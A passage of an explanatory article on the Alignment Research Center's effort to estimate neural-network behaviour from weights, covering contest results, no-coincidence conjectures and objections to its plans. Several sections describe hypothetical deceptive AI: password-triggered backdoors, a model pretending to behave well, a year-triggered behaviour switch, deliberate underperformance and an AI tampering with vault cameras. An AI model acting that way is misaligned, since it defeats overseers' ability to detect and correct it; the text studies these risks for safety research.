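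Purely derived estimates did much worse. A participant's *Phase 1 write-up* on stabilising cumulant propagation at depth 32 reports a squared error nine times that of plain sampling. The method used little compute, which narrowed the gap in score, but it still scored worse than sampling. ARC's third-order method fared no better. The first census reports a 46-fold gain for it at depth 4 but only a 1.3-fold gain at depth 32, where it was also unstable. The census does not name the baseline, but it is probably the second-order method rather than sampling, because the figures appear in a passage on whether higher orders can fix the second-order method's problems. The fourth order was hardly usable, since one participant's attempt ran out of memory at 122 gigabytes.

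The measured growth of the error agrees fairly well with the conjecture. One team found that the squared error grew as the depth to the power 2.69 at third order and 4.13 at fourth order, close to the conjectured powers of 3 and 4. Another participant found that third-order errors grew 3.1-fold, 7.9-fold and then 11.8-fold with successive doublings of depth, the last of which is more than the predicted 8-fold.

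### Errors that carry forward and cancel

Participants also worked out part of the reason. The weights have the right variance to keep activations at a steady size, so a small error in a neuron's mean neither shrinks nor grows as it passes through later layers. Each layer adds its own error, and these errors accumulate over 32 layers.

The errors from different layers are not independent, however. They partly cancel, so correcting one can make the final answer worse. When one entrant replaced the estimated variances in a tuned chain with the true ones, the result was 8.5 times worse. This is a problem for anyone who wants a derivation to explain a network, because an accurate final answer is only weak evidence that the intermediate steps are right.

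Some corrections worked without anyone knowing why. One entrant multiplied the second-order estimates by 0.992, which cut their squared error to about a third and matched the accuracy of third-order propagation with one five-hundredth of the computation. At least three teams arrived at nearly the same constant, but nobody has derived it. Under ARC's rule, it is an observation about the tested networks and can't count as part of a derivation until someone explains it.

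More accurate means and covariances alone would not have solved the problem. One participant supplied the true means and covariances at every layer, so the only remaining error came from treating the next layer's inputs as Gaussian. The squared error was still 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, slightly more than that of plain sampling with the whole budget. The method would have used much less compute than sampling did, but a more accurate answer requires the higher cumulants.

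One team kept ARC's third-order method and added an approximate fourth-order cumulant at each layer, rebuilt from at most four patterns in the covariances. The squared error was 77 per cent lower than with the third-order method alone, and 48 per cent lower than with ARC's full fourth-order method, which needs about 200 times as much computation. The new method was still eight times less accurate than sampling in evenly spread directions.

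The most accurate entries remain unexplained. One participant counted 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. The organisers' final rescore removed two entries with errors so low that no published technique could explain them. The entry that then took first place had about a fifth of the error of the evenly spread directions. No fixed set of positively weighted directions should be able to do that, so its method probably adapts to each network's weights. It is unknown whether the method derives anything from those weights in ARC's sense.

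### Where sampling catches up

jamesrahenry measured where the balance tips, using 48 random networks for each of the deeper shapes. The comparison was between a simple analytic method and plain sampling, with each allowed the computation of 2n runs.

| Width | Depth at which sampling catches up |
|---|---|
| 64 | Below 24 |
| 128 | About 24 |
| 256 | About 32 |
| 512 | 32 to 48 |
| 1,024 | 48 or more |

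Greater width clearly helps, but when width increases fourfold, from 128 to 512, the catch-up depth at most about doubles rather than growing in proportion.

The two methods were level at the Phase 1 shape, but on a much smaller budget than in the contest, where the results were poor. The comparison used 2n runs, which is only 512 for a network of width 256, whereas contestants could use about 65,000. A sampler keeps improving with every extra run, while an analytic method of a given order has a fixed error and can improve only by tracking more quantities. The larger the budget, the more an analytic method needs a workable higher order, and nobody had published one that was good enough at depth 32.

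### Phase 2: 16 layers of 1,024 neurons

For the second phase, the organisers made the network wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The budget again covered about 65,000 runs. Because the new shape was chosen to favour these methods, Phase 2 shows how large their advantage can be under good conditions and does not overturn the result of Phase 1.

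The fullest public account is *Everything we tried* by 504aldo, a participant who was about tenth on the public leaderboard in September. 504aldo began with ARC's factorized third-order method, which would have used 3.7 times the budget at this size. A layer of 1,024 neurons has about a billion third-order cumulants, but the next layer of ReLUs uses only the million or so in which at least two of the three neurons are the same. 504aldo reorganised the calculation around these, which made the third order fit into half the budget.

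Tracking the fourth order in full again took too much compute. 504aldo noticed that its most important part was roughly proportional to the covariances between neurons, with one constant for each layer, so it could be rebuilt with almost no extra compute. This halved the squared error. Later versions mainly reduced the compute needed. The table is in units of 10⁻⁸.

| Method | Squared error | Budget used | Score |
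|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | about 120 | 100% | about 120 |
| ARC's second-order example | 393 | 2% (charged as 10%) | 39 |
| Third order | 4.5 | 50% | 2.2 |
| Third order with rebuilt fourth order | 2.3 | 49% | 1.1 |
| 504aldo's version of September 2026 | 2.1 | 25% | 0.54 |
| Leading entry at that time (method unpublished) | 1.7 | 16% | 0.27 |

504aldo's final score in the table is about 200 times better than sampling's. Its squared error is more than 50 times smaller, and it uses a quarter of the computation. The fourth-order constants came from fitting eight public networks, and 504aldo does not know why the pattern holds, so this step has the same weakness as the factor of 0.992. The main result does not depend on this step, because the plain third-order version was already more than 50 times better than sampling.

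Between the phases, the squared error of ARC's third-order method relative to plain sampling fell by a factor of nearly 500, close to the 512 that the conjecture about depth predicts. In Phase 1, the method's error was about 18 times that of sampling with the full budget, according to the team that compressed the fourth order. In Phase 2, it was about 27 times smaller than that of sampling. The two figures come from different teams and different sets of networks, so such close agreement is partly luck.

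The contest also tested how much of this kind of research language models could do. 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments, while Anthropic's Claude wrote all of the estimator's code. The post lists 25 failed ideas, with measurements for each. Other contestants quickly reused the published code.

Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. One participant expected AIcrowd to name the winners on 15 November, but by early December there was no public sign of official results on unseen networks for either phase, so all the scores above are provisional. A method fitted too closely to the public networks could do worse in the final run, but the gap between the third order and sampling in Phase 2 is probably too large to be explained by overfitting.

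### Is a derivation always faster?

ARC hoped for a while that some mechanistic estimate would always be strictly better than sampling, a stronger claim than its conjecture that one can always match sampling. To define "strictly better", its researchers added up an estimator's squared error over every possible budget. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/n after n runs, so its sum is infinite. An estimator with a finite sum would have to be faster than sampling by at least a small, slowly growing factor.

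The researchers found such estimators for several problems, including the share of true-or-false choices that satisfy a random list of conditions. Then an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a central form of the conjecture. The researchers verified it in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the general conjecture is very likely false. The counterexample does not affect the weaker claim about matching sampling.

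For random networks much wider than they are deep, reasoning from the weights beats running the network by a large factor, in theory and in practice. No published derivation has beaten running the network at 32 layers of 256 neurons. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the depth grows without limit, or on a narrow network as the required accuracy becomes ever stricter. Both theorems assume the weights are independent random draws, so they stop applying once training begins.

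## Does every behaviour have an explanation that can be found?

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it.

Explanations of neural networks might be like the prime factors of a large number, which exist and are easy to check but can be hard to find. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) challenges the reader to find the two prime factors of 35,873,023. Trying the primes in order takes about 700 divisions, but a single multiplication confirms that 5,347 × 6,709 is right. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to find the factors on an ordinary computer.

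Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10 per cent. The goals are to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, to do the same for networks trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. The estimate is for success before broadly superhuman AI makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete. All these odds are the personal judgement of Christiano, who runs the project.

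### Coincidences that need a reason

The belief that explanations exist rests on Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. Gowers gives the example of e^(π√163), which equals 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925 to 14 decimal places. The decimal parts of numbers built this way are usually spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a value this close to a whole number looks like an accident. But number theorists can write it as the whole number 640,320³ + 744 plus a series of tiny terms.

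The reason need not be a proof. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, gives the example that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. Below 100, there are 13 of the first kind and 11 of the second. Heuristically, the two remainders should be equally common when we count powers of primes along with the primes. The square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1, so slightly fewer primes have that remainder. When Neyman wrote, the only known proofs of the bias assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

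Some coincidences are just luck. Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, added them to 1,000,000 and got 1,006,441, which is prime. The chance of that was about 7 per cent, and nobody would look for a reason. Gowers therefore limits the principle to "natural" statements, but "natural" is hard to define.

ARC hopes to replace this matter of taste with a count. Hilton explains that 10 bits can describe 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about 10 will be true by luck. Under the principle, there are reasons only if far more than 10 are true. By this standard, the closeness of e^(π√163) to a whole number does need an explanation. The chance of being that close is about 1 in 2³⁹, while the formula takes perhaps 20 bits to write down. Among all formulas of that length, we would expect far fewer than one to come that close by luck.

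### A precise version for circuits

Gowers's principle is too informal to prove or refute, so ARC looked for a similar statement that was precise. Its version is about reversible circuits, whose gates never turn two different inputs into the same output, so the whole circuit only rearranges the set of possible bit strings.

The circuits take and return 3n bits. Surprisingly, no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of them would have a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing such an output, so we would expect about 2ⁿ such outputs, and the chance of none would be about e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 10, we would expect 1,024, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

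Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some structure that explains it. More exactly, the conjecture is that there is a checking program, V, which receives a circuit and a string of advice and meets these conditions:

- V runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.
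- For every circuit with the property, there is advice of polynomial length that makes V accept.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The allowance for the remaining 1 per cent is essential because, if V had to reject every circuit without the property, the advice would amount to a proof. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would imply short proofs for all the hard verification problems that most complexity theorists believe have none.

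Because of this allowance, V can accept an argument that is reasonable but turns out to be wrong. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. The last n bits of the output then depend only on the other 2n bits of the input, so there are only 2ⁿ separate chances to get an output ending in n zeros. The chance of having none rises to about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V has to accept every circuit of this kind that has the property, but it may be unable to distinguish them from those that don't. It can therefore accept all circuits of this kind on the advice that they leave the first n bits unchanged, which makes the property unsurprising but doesn't prove that it holds.

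ARC rejected some simpler versions. The first was about circuits with a single output that always return 1. V could check that property well enough without any advice, by running the circuit on a few random inputs. The property would also not be surprising, because many deep random circuits made of ordinary gates return the same answer on every input.

The estimate of e^(−2ⁿ) assumes that deep random reversible circuits behave like random shuffles. Gowers conjectured that no efficient test can distinguish the two. According to *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026), this was still wide open in October 2026, and proving it would prove that P ≠ NP. ARC needs only the much weaker claim that the property is rare among random circuits. Mathematicians have already proved that the outputs of such circuits are nearly independent, which is enough.

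The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that its conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to show that no circuit has the property by chance. ARC can realistically hope only to find a particular V that seems to work. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks can be explained and change its research direction.

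Even if the conjecture is true, it is weaker than ARC needs. It allows advice of any polynomial length, even the tenth power of the circuit's size, whereas ARC expects a length roughly proportional to the size. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. But the conjecture is only that the advice exists, so it supports the first bet and not the second.

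### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed a similar conjecture for random neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They first needed networks that behave like random functions, and ordinary ReLU networks do not.

Suppose two inputs have a correlation of k at one layer of a very wide random network. For ReLU, their correlation at the next layer is

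0.318 + 0.5k + 0.159k² + …

The constant term comes from the ReLU's average output of 0.399. It makes even unrelated inputs look similar after one layer, and they become more similar with depth. If every neuron subtracts 0.399 from its output, the constant term disappears and the correlation between inputs shrinks towards zero. The table shows how the correlation changes for two inputs that start at 0.5.

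| Layers passed | ReLU | ReLU minus 0.399 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.23 |

Dunbar and Aaronson show that the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is non-linear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve that passes through zero, meets this condition without any adjustment. In a deep ReLU network, the outputs are all similar, so it would not be much of a coincidence if they all shared some feature.

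Their conjecture concerns tanh networks with n neurons per layer, n outputs and a depth proportional to log n. Each input is a list of n entries, each +1 or −1, so there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. The surprising property is that no input makes all n outputs negative. As before, V must accept every network with the property when given suitable advice, and must reject 99 per cent of random networks whatever the advice.

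As worded, however, the property is not rare enough. Each input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making all n outputs negative, and there are 2ⁿ inputs, so we expect one such input per network. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37 per cent of random networks have none. V would have to accept all of these, so it could not reject 99 per cent of random networks. An easy repair is to make the property concern only half of the outputs. We would then expect 2^(n/2) such inputs per network, and networks with none would again be extremely rare.

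Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether ARC's conjecture is true. In their view, if it holds and someone finds an accurate V, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it fails, inscrutable circuits could be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. The second inference is weaker, because a handful of inexplicable circuits of each size would make the conjecture false. Both conjectures also concern random draws, which training does not produce.

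### Do we remember only the explained cases?

The main evidence for the first bet is that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained surprising results, but this record could be biased. Explained patterns get into textbooks, while unexplained ones may be forgotten or remain on lists of open problems, where they don't count as failures. Mathematicians also choose subjects in which they expect to make progress. ARC's sample of unsolved problems from Wikipedia reduces the bias towards solved cases, but it still includes only problems that people had found interesting.

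Hadamard matrices are an awkward case. These are square tables of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4, but the presumption of independence suggests the opposite. For 16 rows, it predicts an average of only about 0.00000002 such tables, because so many pairs of rows have to agree in exactly half of their places.

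Tables with 16 rows exist because we can build them from smaller ones. If we arrange four copies of a Hadamard matrix in a square and reverse all the signs in one copy, we get a Hadamard matrix of twice the size. This accounts for 16, 32, 64 and so on, and other constructions account for many other sizes. But as of early 2025, ARC's researchers had not found a simple argument that covers every multiple of 4. Because they accept the no-coincidence principle, they must hold that either the conjecture is false or it has a simple explanation that nobody has found.

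Facts discovered by AI could provide a less biased test, because nobody chose them for being easy to understand. In July 2026, for example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used AI to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map never sends two points to the same place if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how much it stretches volume near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. Alpöge's map sends both (1, 0, 2) and (0, 6, −142) to (2, 6, 0). For its determinant to be constant, many terms have to cancel exactly, and a coincidence like that should have a reason. Counting how many such discoveries get explained would be more informative than recalling famous cases.

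The historical record makes the principle plausible for facts that people can state briefly, but extending it to a network with a trillion parameters is a very large extrapolation. ARC's core hypothesis is that such a network is more complex than other computations but not different in kind. In August, Christiano described a bolder conjecture, that mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra computation than the best empirical method on every problem. In December, ARC reported that a claim close to this one is very likely false.

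### Looking for explanations during training

*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an older essay by Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, gives an argument for the second bet. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Suppose some behaviour of GPT-3 has an explanation that takes no more than 175 billion numbers to write down. An explanation of that length is far too long for a person to understand, but a computer could search for it. Finding it by trying every possibility would take no longer than finding the network the same way, because there would be no more possible explanations than possible networks.

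Training, however, improves the network through small changes rather than by trying every possibility, so the argument has to work for each change. Suppose we have a good explanation of the network after 1,000 steps, and step 1,001 changes the network slightly. If an equally small change to the explanation is enough to make it fit the new network, a search can update the explanation as training proceeds. Christiano thought that if this worked for a simple search based on random changes, it would probably work for gradient descent too.

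The Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours, may be a counterexample. The rule takes perhaps 200 bits to describe, but the explanation for some regularity in the grid might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells, which would make it longer than the description of the system.

Christiano answers that a pattern can cause a noticeable regularity only if it appears often enough when the grid starts from random cells. The glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid, does appear often. A search that simulates as many random cells as the model does should find gliders just as quickly. So the revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it.

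When Christiano wrote the essay, ARC had neither a strong argument that this holds in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample. One difficulty is that a gradual search needs a measure of progress, and some essential steps barely improve the score, such as finding the pattern of NOTs in ARC's circuit.

The 2026 essay restates the bet as a question of scale. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviour, and ARC hopes gradient descent can also find explanations for it. The history of mathematics gives some support for this hope, but it doesn't show how the effort of finding a behaviour compares with the effort of explaining it in a system the size of a language model.

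### Programs that hide how they work

Cryptography provides the strongest reason to think that the weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting a program so that it behaves exactly as before but its code becomes unreadable. Formally, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient method can tell which obfuscated version came from which program. In the essay for the Alignment Research Center, Winer explains that if someone obfuscated a network's weights, a reader could learn nothing practical from them beyond what the network does on the inputs the reader tries.

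Suppose a network misbehaves only when its input contains a particular 100-digit password. Random testing would never find the password, and if the network were obfuscated, studying its weights might not reveal it either. Dunbar and Aaronson mention the possibility of such obfuscation as one reason theorists have made little progress in understanding how AI models work internally.

An obfuscated program still has a complete explanation, which consists of the original program and the random choices made in rewriting it. Anyone who has both can repeat the rewriting and check that it produces the same code. Like the factors of a product of two large primes, this explanation is easy to check, but nobody can recover it from the finished object in a reasonable time.

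This is a worst case. Ordinary training does not run an obfuscation program, and many trained networks may be much easier to read. But ARC wants estimates that remain reliable even when a network has learned to conceal something, so it cannot assume that the weights will be readable.

### Learning from the training history

ARC proposes watching the network during training, recording new structure as it forms, and giving this record to the estimator as advice. ARC hopes this would provide an advantage similar to that of someone who saw a program before it was obfuscated and so doesn't have to decipher the obfuscated version.

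Winer gives two examples of what the record should include. A network might learn that certain compounds improve refrigerators but damage the ozone layer, or that a certain kind of Go position calls for a certain kind of move. Each time the network learned such a fact, that fact would be added to the advice. If the network later used a fact unknown to humans in a harmful plan, the estimator could use the same fact to recognise the danger. Winer thinks extracting all such facts would be infeasible from the finished network but would probably be possible during training.

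The plan needs access to the training process. If the developers kept the data, the code and the random seed, someone could repeat the training and watch it, but this would take as much computation as the original training. Even with access, ARC still needs a way to turn a record of every change to a trillion weights, which would be much longer than the list of weights itself, into useful advice.

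### Separating structure from randomness

ARC's best guess about the form of this advice comes from the theory of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a thousand zeros, but a thousand random bits generally need a program about as long as the string itself, even though they have no structure worth describing.

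A related measure, sophistication, counts only the structured part. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set of strings in which the given string is typical. For example, suppose a string of 1,000 bits has 900 ones in random positions. The description "strings of 1,000 bits with exactly 900 ones" takes perhaps 20 bits. Picking out this string from the set takes about another 464 bits, but those bits show no further pattern.

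The same idea could apply to weights. Suppose a table of weights has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and each of its million entries is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, plus random noise. The structure is the 2,000 row and column numbers, which an estimator could use as advice. It could then treat the noise as it treats the weights of a random network. ARC hopes to turn explaining one unusual network into estimating the average behaviour of typical networks from a suitable distribution.

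The method is safe only if what remains has no relevant structure. An estimator that cannot detect a hidden password check could count it as noise. Whether something looks random also depends on how much computation the observer can use. A computer can generate a million random-looking bits from a short seed, and someone without the seed may have no practical way to discover the pattern. Winer therefore prefers versions of these measures that limit how long the programs may run.

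### A short description of AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without human games. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight in its network, so a short program can describe the whole network, however many weights it has.

This description does not give us a quick way to predict what AlphaZero will do. To get the weights from it, we would have to repeat the entire training process, and we would still have to explain the network. Winer suggests that the advice might instead be a series of programs. The first would be short and very slow, the next longer but faster, and so on. A longer program might save time by including some of what the network had learned, such as the value of different pieces, instead of relearning it through millions of games.

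Winer notes that this connects ARC's two ideas. A short program that produces the network describes a way the network could have arisen, and watching training shows how it actually did. ARC does not yet fully understand the connection. AlphaZero is also an unusually simple case, because the rules of the games define its whole environment. For a language model, the short program would also have to include the training text.

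In June 2026, Winer described much of this work as half-baked because ARC still had no non-trivial example that it fully understood. ARC's successes with random networks do not change this, because those networks have no learned structure to describe. In August, when a reader asked what scale of network ARC was working on, Christiano replied that ARC could not yet succeed even with the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. ARC had earlier judged its progress less harshly, and counted the 10-parameter model as fully understood.

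The same reader claimed to have explained the 432-parameter model and to have calculated from its weights an accuracy of 0.953019. The reader reported that sampling gave exactly the same figure. If the two calculations were independent, agreement to six decimal places would normally require tens of billions of random runs. Both figures more likely came from the same set of inputs, in which case the match does not show that the accuracy was derived from the weights. The code is private, so outsiders cannot check.

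## Which facts have to be taken from the data?

ARC's researchers have worked mainly on networks whose inputs follow a known rule, such as independent draws from a Gaussian. Nobody can write down such a rule for a language model's input text. Much of the model's output is correct only because of facts about the world, which can't be established from the weights. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, expected the project to fail on this point more than on any other. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans, and Christiano replied to the posts at length in 2026.

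### Facts that are not in the weights

Given the word "Barack", OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 continues with "Obama", and we can derive that continuation from the weights. Suppose that "Obama" follows "Barack" 95 per cent of the time in written text. The model is then right 95 per cent of the time, but this figure depends on what people write. It has causes outside the network, such as the 2008 election and the political conditions behind it, and those have causes of their own. Matolcsi calls facts like this figure empirical regularities and argues that an explanation of the network has to accept them as given.

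A language model may also behave nicely in every test where the prompt asks it to, and someone could accept this as another regularity of the training data without explaining it further. But a model that was only pretending would show the same regularity, so that explanation wouldn't help with the problem ARC cares about. Matolcsi wanted to know which regularities ARC would accept without further explanation. ARC had no answer while Matolcsi was there, and its researchers often put off other hard questions until they could settle this one.

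At that time, ARC expected to treat even some logical facts as given, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano now rejects this. If we accept the value of a queen without a reason, it is hard to say why we shouldn't accept "the model tells the truth" without one too. ARC now holds that every fact about a purely computational system needs a derivation, and that only facts about an unknown input distribution may come from observation.

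Christiano's example is a chess program that is 96.2 per cent less likely to beat a particular opponent once it loses its queen. ARC should be able to derive that number more accurately than by playing out many games. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano adds that this requires an explanation of both players. Gradient descent would find the explanation of a neural network, but people would have to write some of the explanation of a hand-written opponent themselves. The requirement to be more accurate than playing the games may be too strong, since ARC reported in December that a general claim of this kind is very likely false. A derivation that was only as accurate as playing the games would be enough to show that the queen's value is not a brute fact.

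The new line handles Matolcsi's example of good behaviour fairly well. ARC is allowed to learn by counting that polite requests usually get helpful replies, since that is a fact about the training text. But it has to derive whether this network gives helpful replies, because that depends on a computation.

A loophole remains, because someone could describe the data as "prompts drawn at random, leaving out any on which model M misbehaves". M's good behaviour would then follow from a supposed fact about the data. Christiano closes the loophole by preferring simpler facts. Naming the pair "Barack" and "Obama" from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes about 31 bits. The rule about M has to specify M, which could take a trillion parameters, and no sensible learning method would adopt such a complicated hypothesis. ARC hopes to collect a huge number of simple facts, together about as large as some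 part of the model, and derive the model's performance from them.

If someone fills in a table of answers at random and trains a network to reproduce it, the data can't be described more simply than by listing the whole table. Christiano expects models that do interesting internal work, such as planning, to be different, because much of their behaviour follows from that work and a smaller set of facts about the data.

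### Apples and the Moon

ARC planned to search for explanations during training, limiting the search to some fraction of the training compute. A loss function would score explanations so that the search would start with whatever was important and easy to explain. Matolcsi uses "capacity allocation" to refer to the problem of directing this limited compute to the right things.

A model might learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and use both facts without learning a theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that just listed them. But if the loss function favours such derivations, the search for an explanation may use its compute to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never learned, and run out before it finds anything related to deception. Such discoveries could take arbitrarily more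 compute than training the model did.

Matolcsi doubts that it would help to explain only the model's reasoning and leave out its beliefs about the world, because the two are probably hard to separate. To estimate how likely a model is to attempt a coup, for example, we may need to know what it believes about the conditions in which people will use it. The model's reasoning could also be full of quirks that the model can't explain, as human psychology is. It is also unclear what it would mean to limit the search to what the model "understands" in the case of a network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers.

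ARC also considered starting from a detector that classifies the model's actions as catastrophic or harmless. The search would trace the detector's output back to the parts of the model that affect it, and explain only those parts. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no actual plan for doing the tracing.

A defender of the plan replied that training already solves a similar problem. Gradient descent memorises "Obama" but compresses thousands of facts about falling fruit into something more general. Nobody specifies these choices, which result from reducing the loss. A good loss function for explanations might lead to the same choices, so that an explanation takes as given only what the model had to memorise. A sceptic in the same discussion objected that training only has to find whatever predicts well, while the search for explanations has to find any scheming, even if it doesn't improve the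 model's predictions, without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't improve them.

### One explanation for many questions

In 2026, Christiano's answer was to stop writing explanations for particular questions. ARC used to imagine an estimator that received a quantity and an argument about it. It now imagines a family of estimators, one for each computing budget, and a single explanation of the whole network. A network with a trillion parameters would get an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters, built up during training. The explanation would have to help answer typical questions about the network that weren't known in advance. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need about n more bits of advice.

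The explanation describes the structure and leaves the other details to the estimator, as with the circuit in which only ten bits matter, so nobody has to rank those details by importance. With a larger budget, the estimator captures more of the unstructured detail and the explanation stays the same length.

This largely removes the budgeting problem for the computation itself, if such explanations exist and training can find them. But Matolcsi found it daunting that ARC would have to begin the explanation while the model is learning to predict text, which makes up most of a language model's training, long before anyone knows which questions will matter. Matolcsi also pointed out that a company might only be fine-tuning a model it had first trained years earlier. ARC would then have missed the start of training, and might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. Christiano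 acknowledges that the changes make ARC's programme look much more ambitious, and says they move the difficulty to its earlier steps.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does allow an explanation to include one kind of computational fact without giving a reason for it. Suppose a training procedure generates 1,000 random tables of 1,024 bits and keeps the one with the most 1s. About 55 per cent of that table will be 1s, although nothing in its structure accounts for the excess. A program that monitored the training could report the selection, but the estimator couldn't check the report. ARC thinks the estimator should accept it anyway.

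That is reasonable for a table, but training also selects language models for passing tests. "Training selected this model for good behaviour" would also be true of a model that was pretending. As a safeguard, ARC requires the estimates to be accurate on average over training runs. This would expose an explanation that often gave wrong estimates, but might miss one that was wrong only in rare cases.

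The observations about apples and the Moon are facts about the world, so the new plan still has to deal with them. Christiano accepts that ARC still has a capacity allocation problem, because it has to decide which facts about the data to learn. Preferring simple facts could even lead ARC to learn gravity instead of the two separate observations. Christiano wants ARC to learn roughly the facts that the model learned, which is close to ARC's position when Matolcsi objected.

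### Calculators, search engines and people

Many models now rely on things outside their weights. If a model solves maths problems by writing and running Python code, its success depends partly on the Python interpreter. If it searches the web, its success depends on what is on the web. If it talks to people, its success depends on how they behave.

ARC used to say that the explanation only needed to contain as much information about these things as the model did. Matolcsi could not see what such an explanation would explain. A model may contain a wrong account of why it succeeds, or no account at all, so explaining why the model predicts success is different from explaining why it succeeds.

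Christiano replies that ARC wants to explain the model's actual success, and that the explanation can include learned facts about the environment. One might be that typing an expression into the calculator returns the right value. For example, we might derive from the weights that a model writes the correct expression for 90 per cent of problems, and find by testing that the calculator is right 99 per cent of the time. If we presume the two errors are independent, the model should succeed on about 89 per cent of problems. The model's beliefs about the calculator matter only if they affect what it types.

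ARC would represent these facts with flexible machine-learning models, trained to predict the quantities needed for the derivation rather than every bit of the data. Christiano suggests that the facts should cover everything about the environment that ARC needs to predict the loss of the model being explained. That model learns about its environment by reducing its loss, so ARC should then learn at least as much as the model could have.

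This answers Matolcsi's question about what ARC is explaining. The argument about how much to learn is less complete, because it covers only facts that affect the loss on the training data. Hilton gives the example of a model that changes its behaviour when it infers that the year is 2032. If no training prompt suggests that year, the switch has no effect on the loss. An estimator might still find the switch in the weights and work out what it does, but it could not learn from the training data how often prompts will trigger it.

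Some people in the discussion suggested avoiding the unknown distribution by having a second network generate the prompts from Gaussian noise and a third decide which outputs count as catastrophic. How often the model causes a catastrophe would then be a purely mathematical question. But the generator would have learned from real data, so ARC would have to explain why it produces those prompts. One ARC researcher had hoped to leave empirical regularities for later, but conceded after further thought that no realistic application could avoid them.

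### Explanations that appeal to goals

Most shoppers expect to find food on the shelves in the morning, though few could describe the supply chain. They reason that the shop employs competent people to stock the shelves. Matolcsi calls this a teleological explanation, one that appeals to a goal, and thinks there is no other concise way to explain events in a world full of agents.

Such explanations can leave out what matters. Suppose an AI's job is to protect a diamond in a vault, and cameras show the diamond in its place. We could explain the pictures by saying that the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond. That would be just as true if the AI had tampered with the cameras and let someone take the diamond. Matolcsi did not know how much of this kind of reasoning ARC could allow in an explanation.

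Under the distinction between data and computation, ARC has to derive the AI's own behaviour, because its weights are available, and can't assume a goal as a premise. Christiano says in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* that the word "trying" will never appear in the system's output. If a chess program sometimes deliberately plays badly, its estimated chance of winning should fall in those games, because the derivation includes the mechanism that makes it play badly.

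The AI might also hire people or build another AI to guard the vault. ARC has no weights to analyse for people, and may not have the weights of an AI that does not exist yet. Matolcsi thinks it would be very dangerous to assume that these agents will pursue their assigned goals by legitimate means. Christiano agrees that nobody, including the AI that built it, could be sure how the new AI would behave. ARC would share its methods with AIs that do research, as it would with human researchers, but does not promise that every later system will be aligned. Christiano has therefore conceded this objection and narrowed the aim of the project.

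Even when no other agent is involved, an accurate estimate of what the cameras will show does not establish that the diamond is there. Christiano suggests defining the diamond's presence as whatever normally causes certain patterns in the observations, but he describes this as far from a complete story. ARC is trying to solve the same problem with mechanistic anomaly detection, a method it hopes to develop for noticing when good results have an unusual cause.

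### Why sample the data but not the model?

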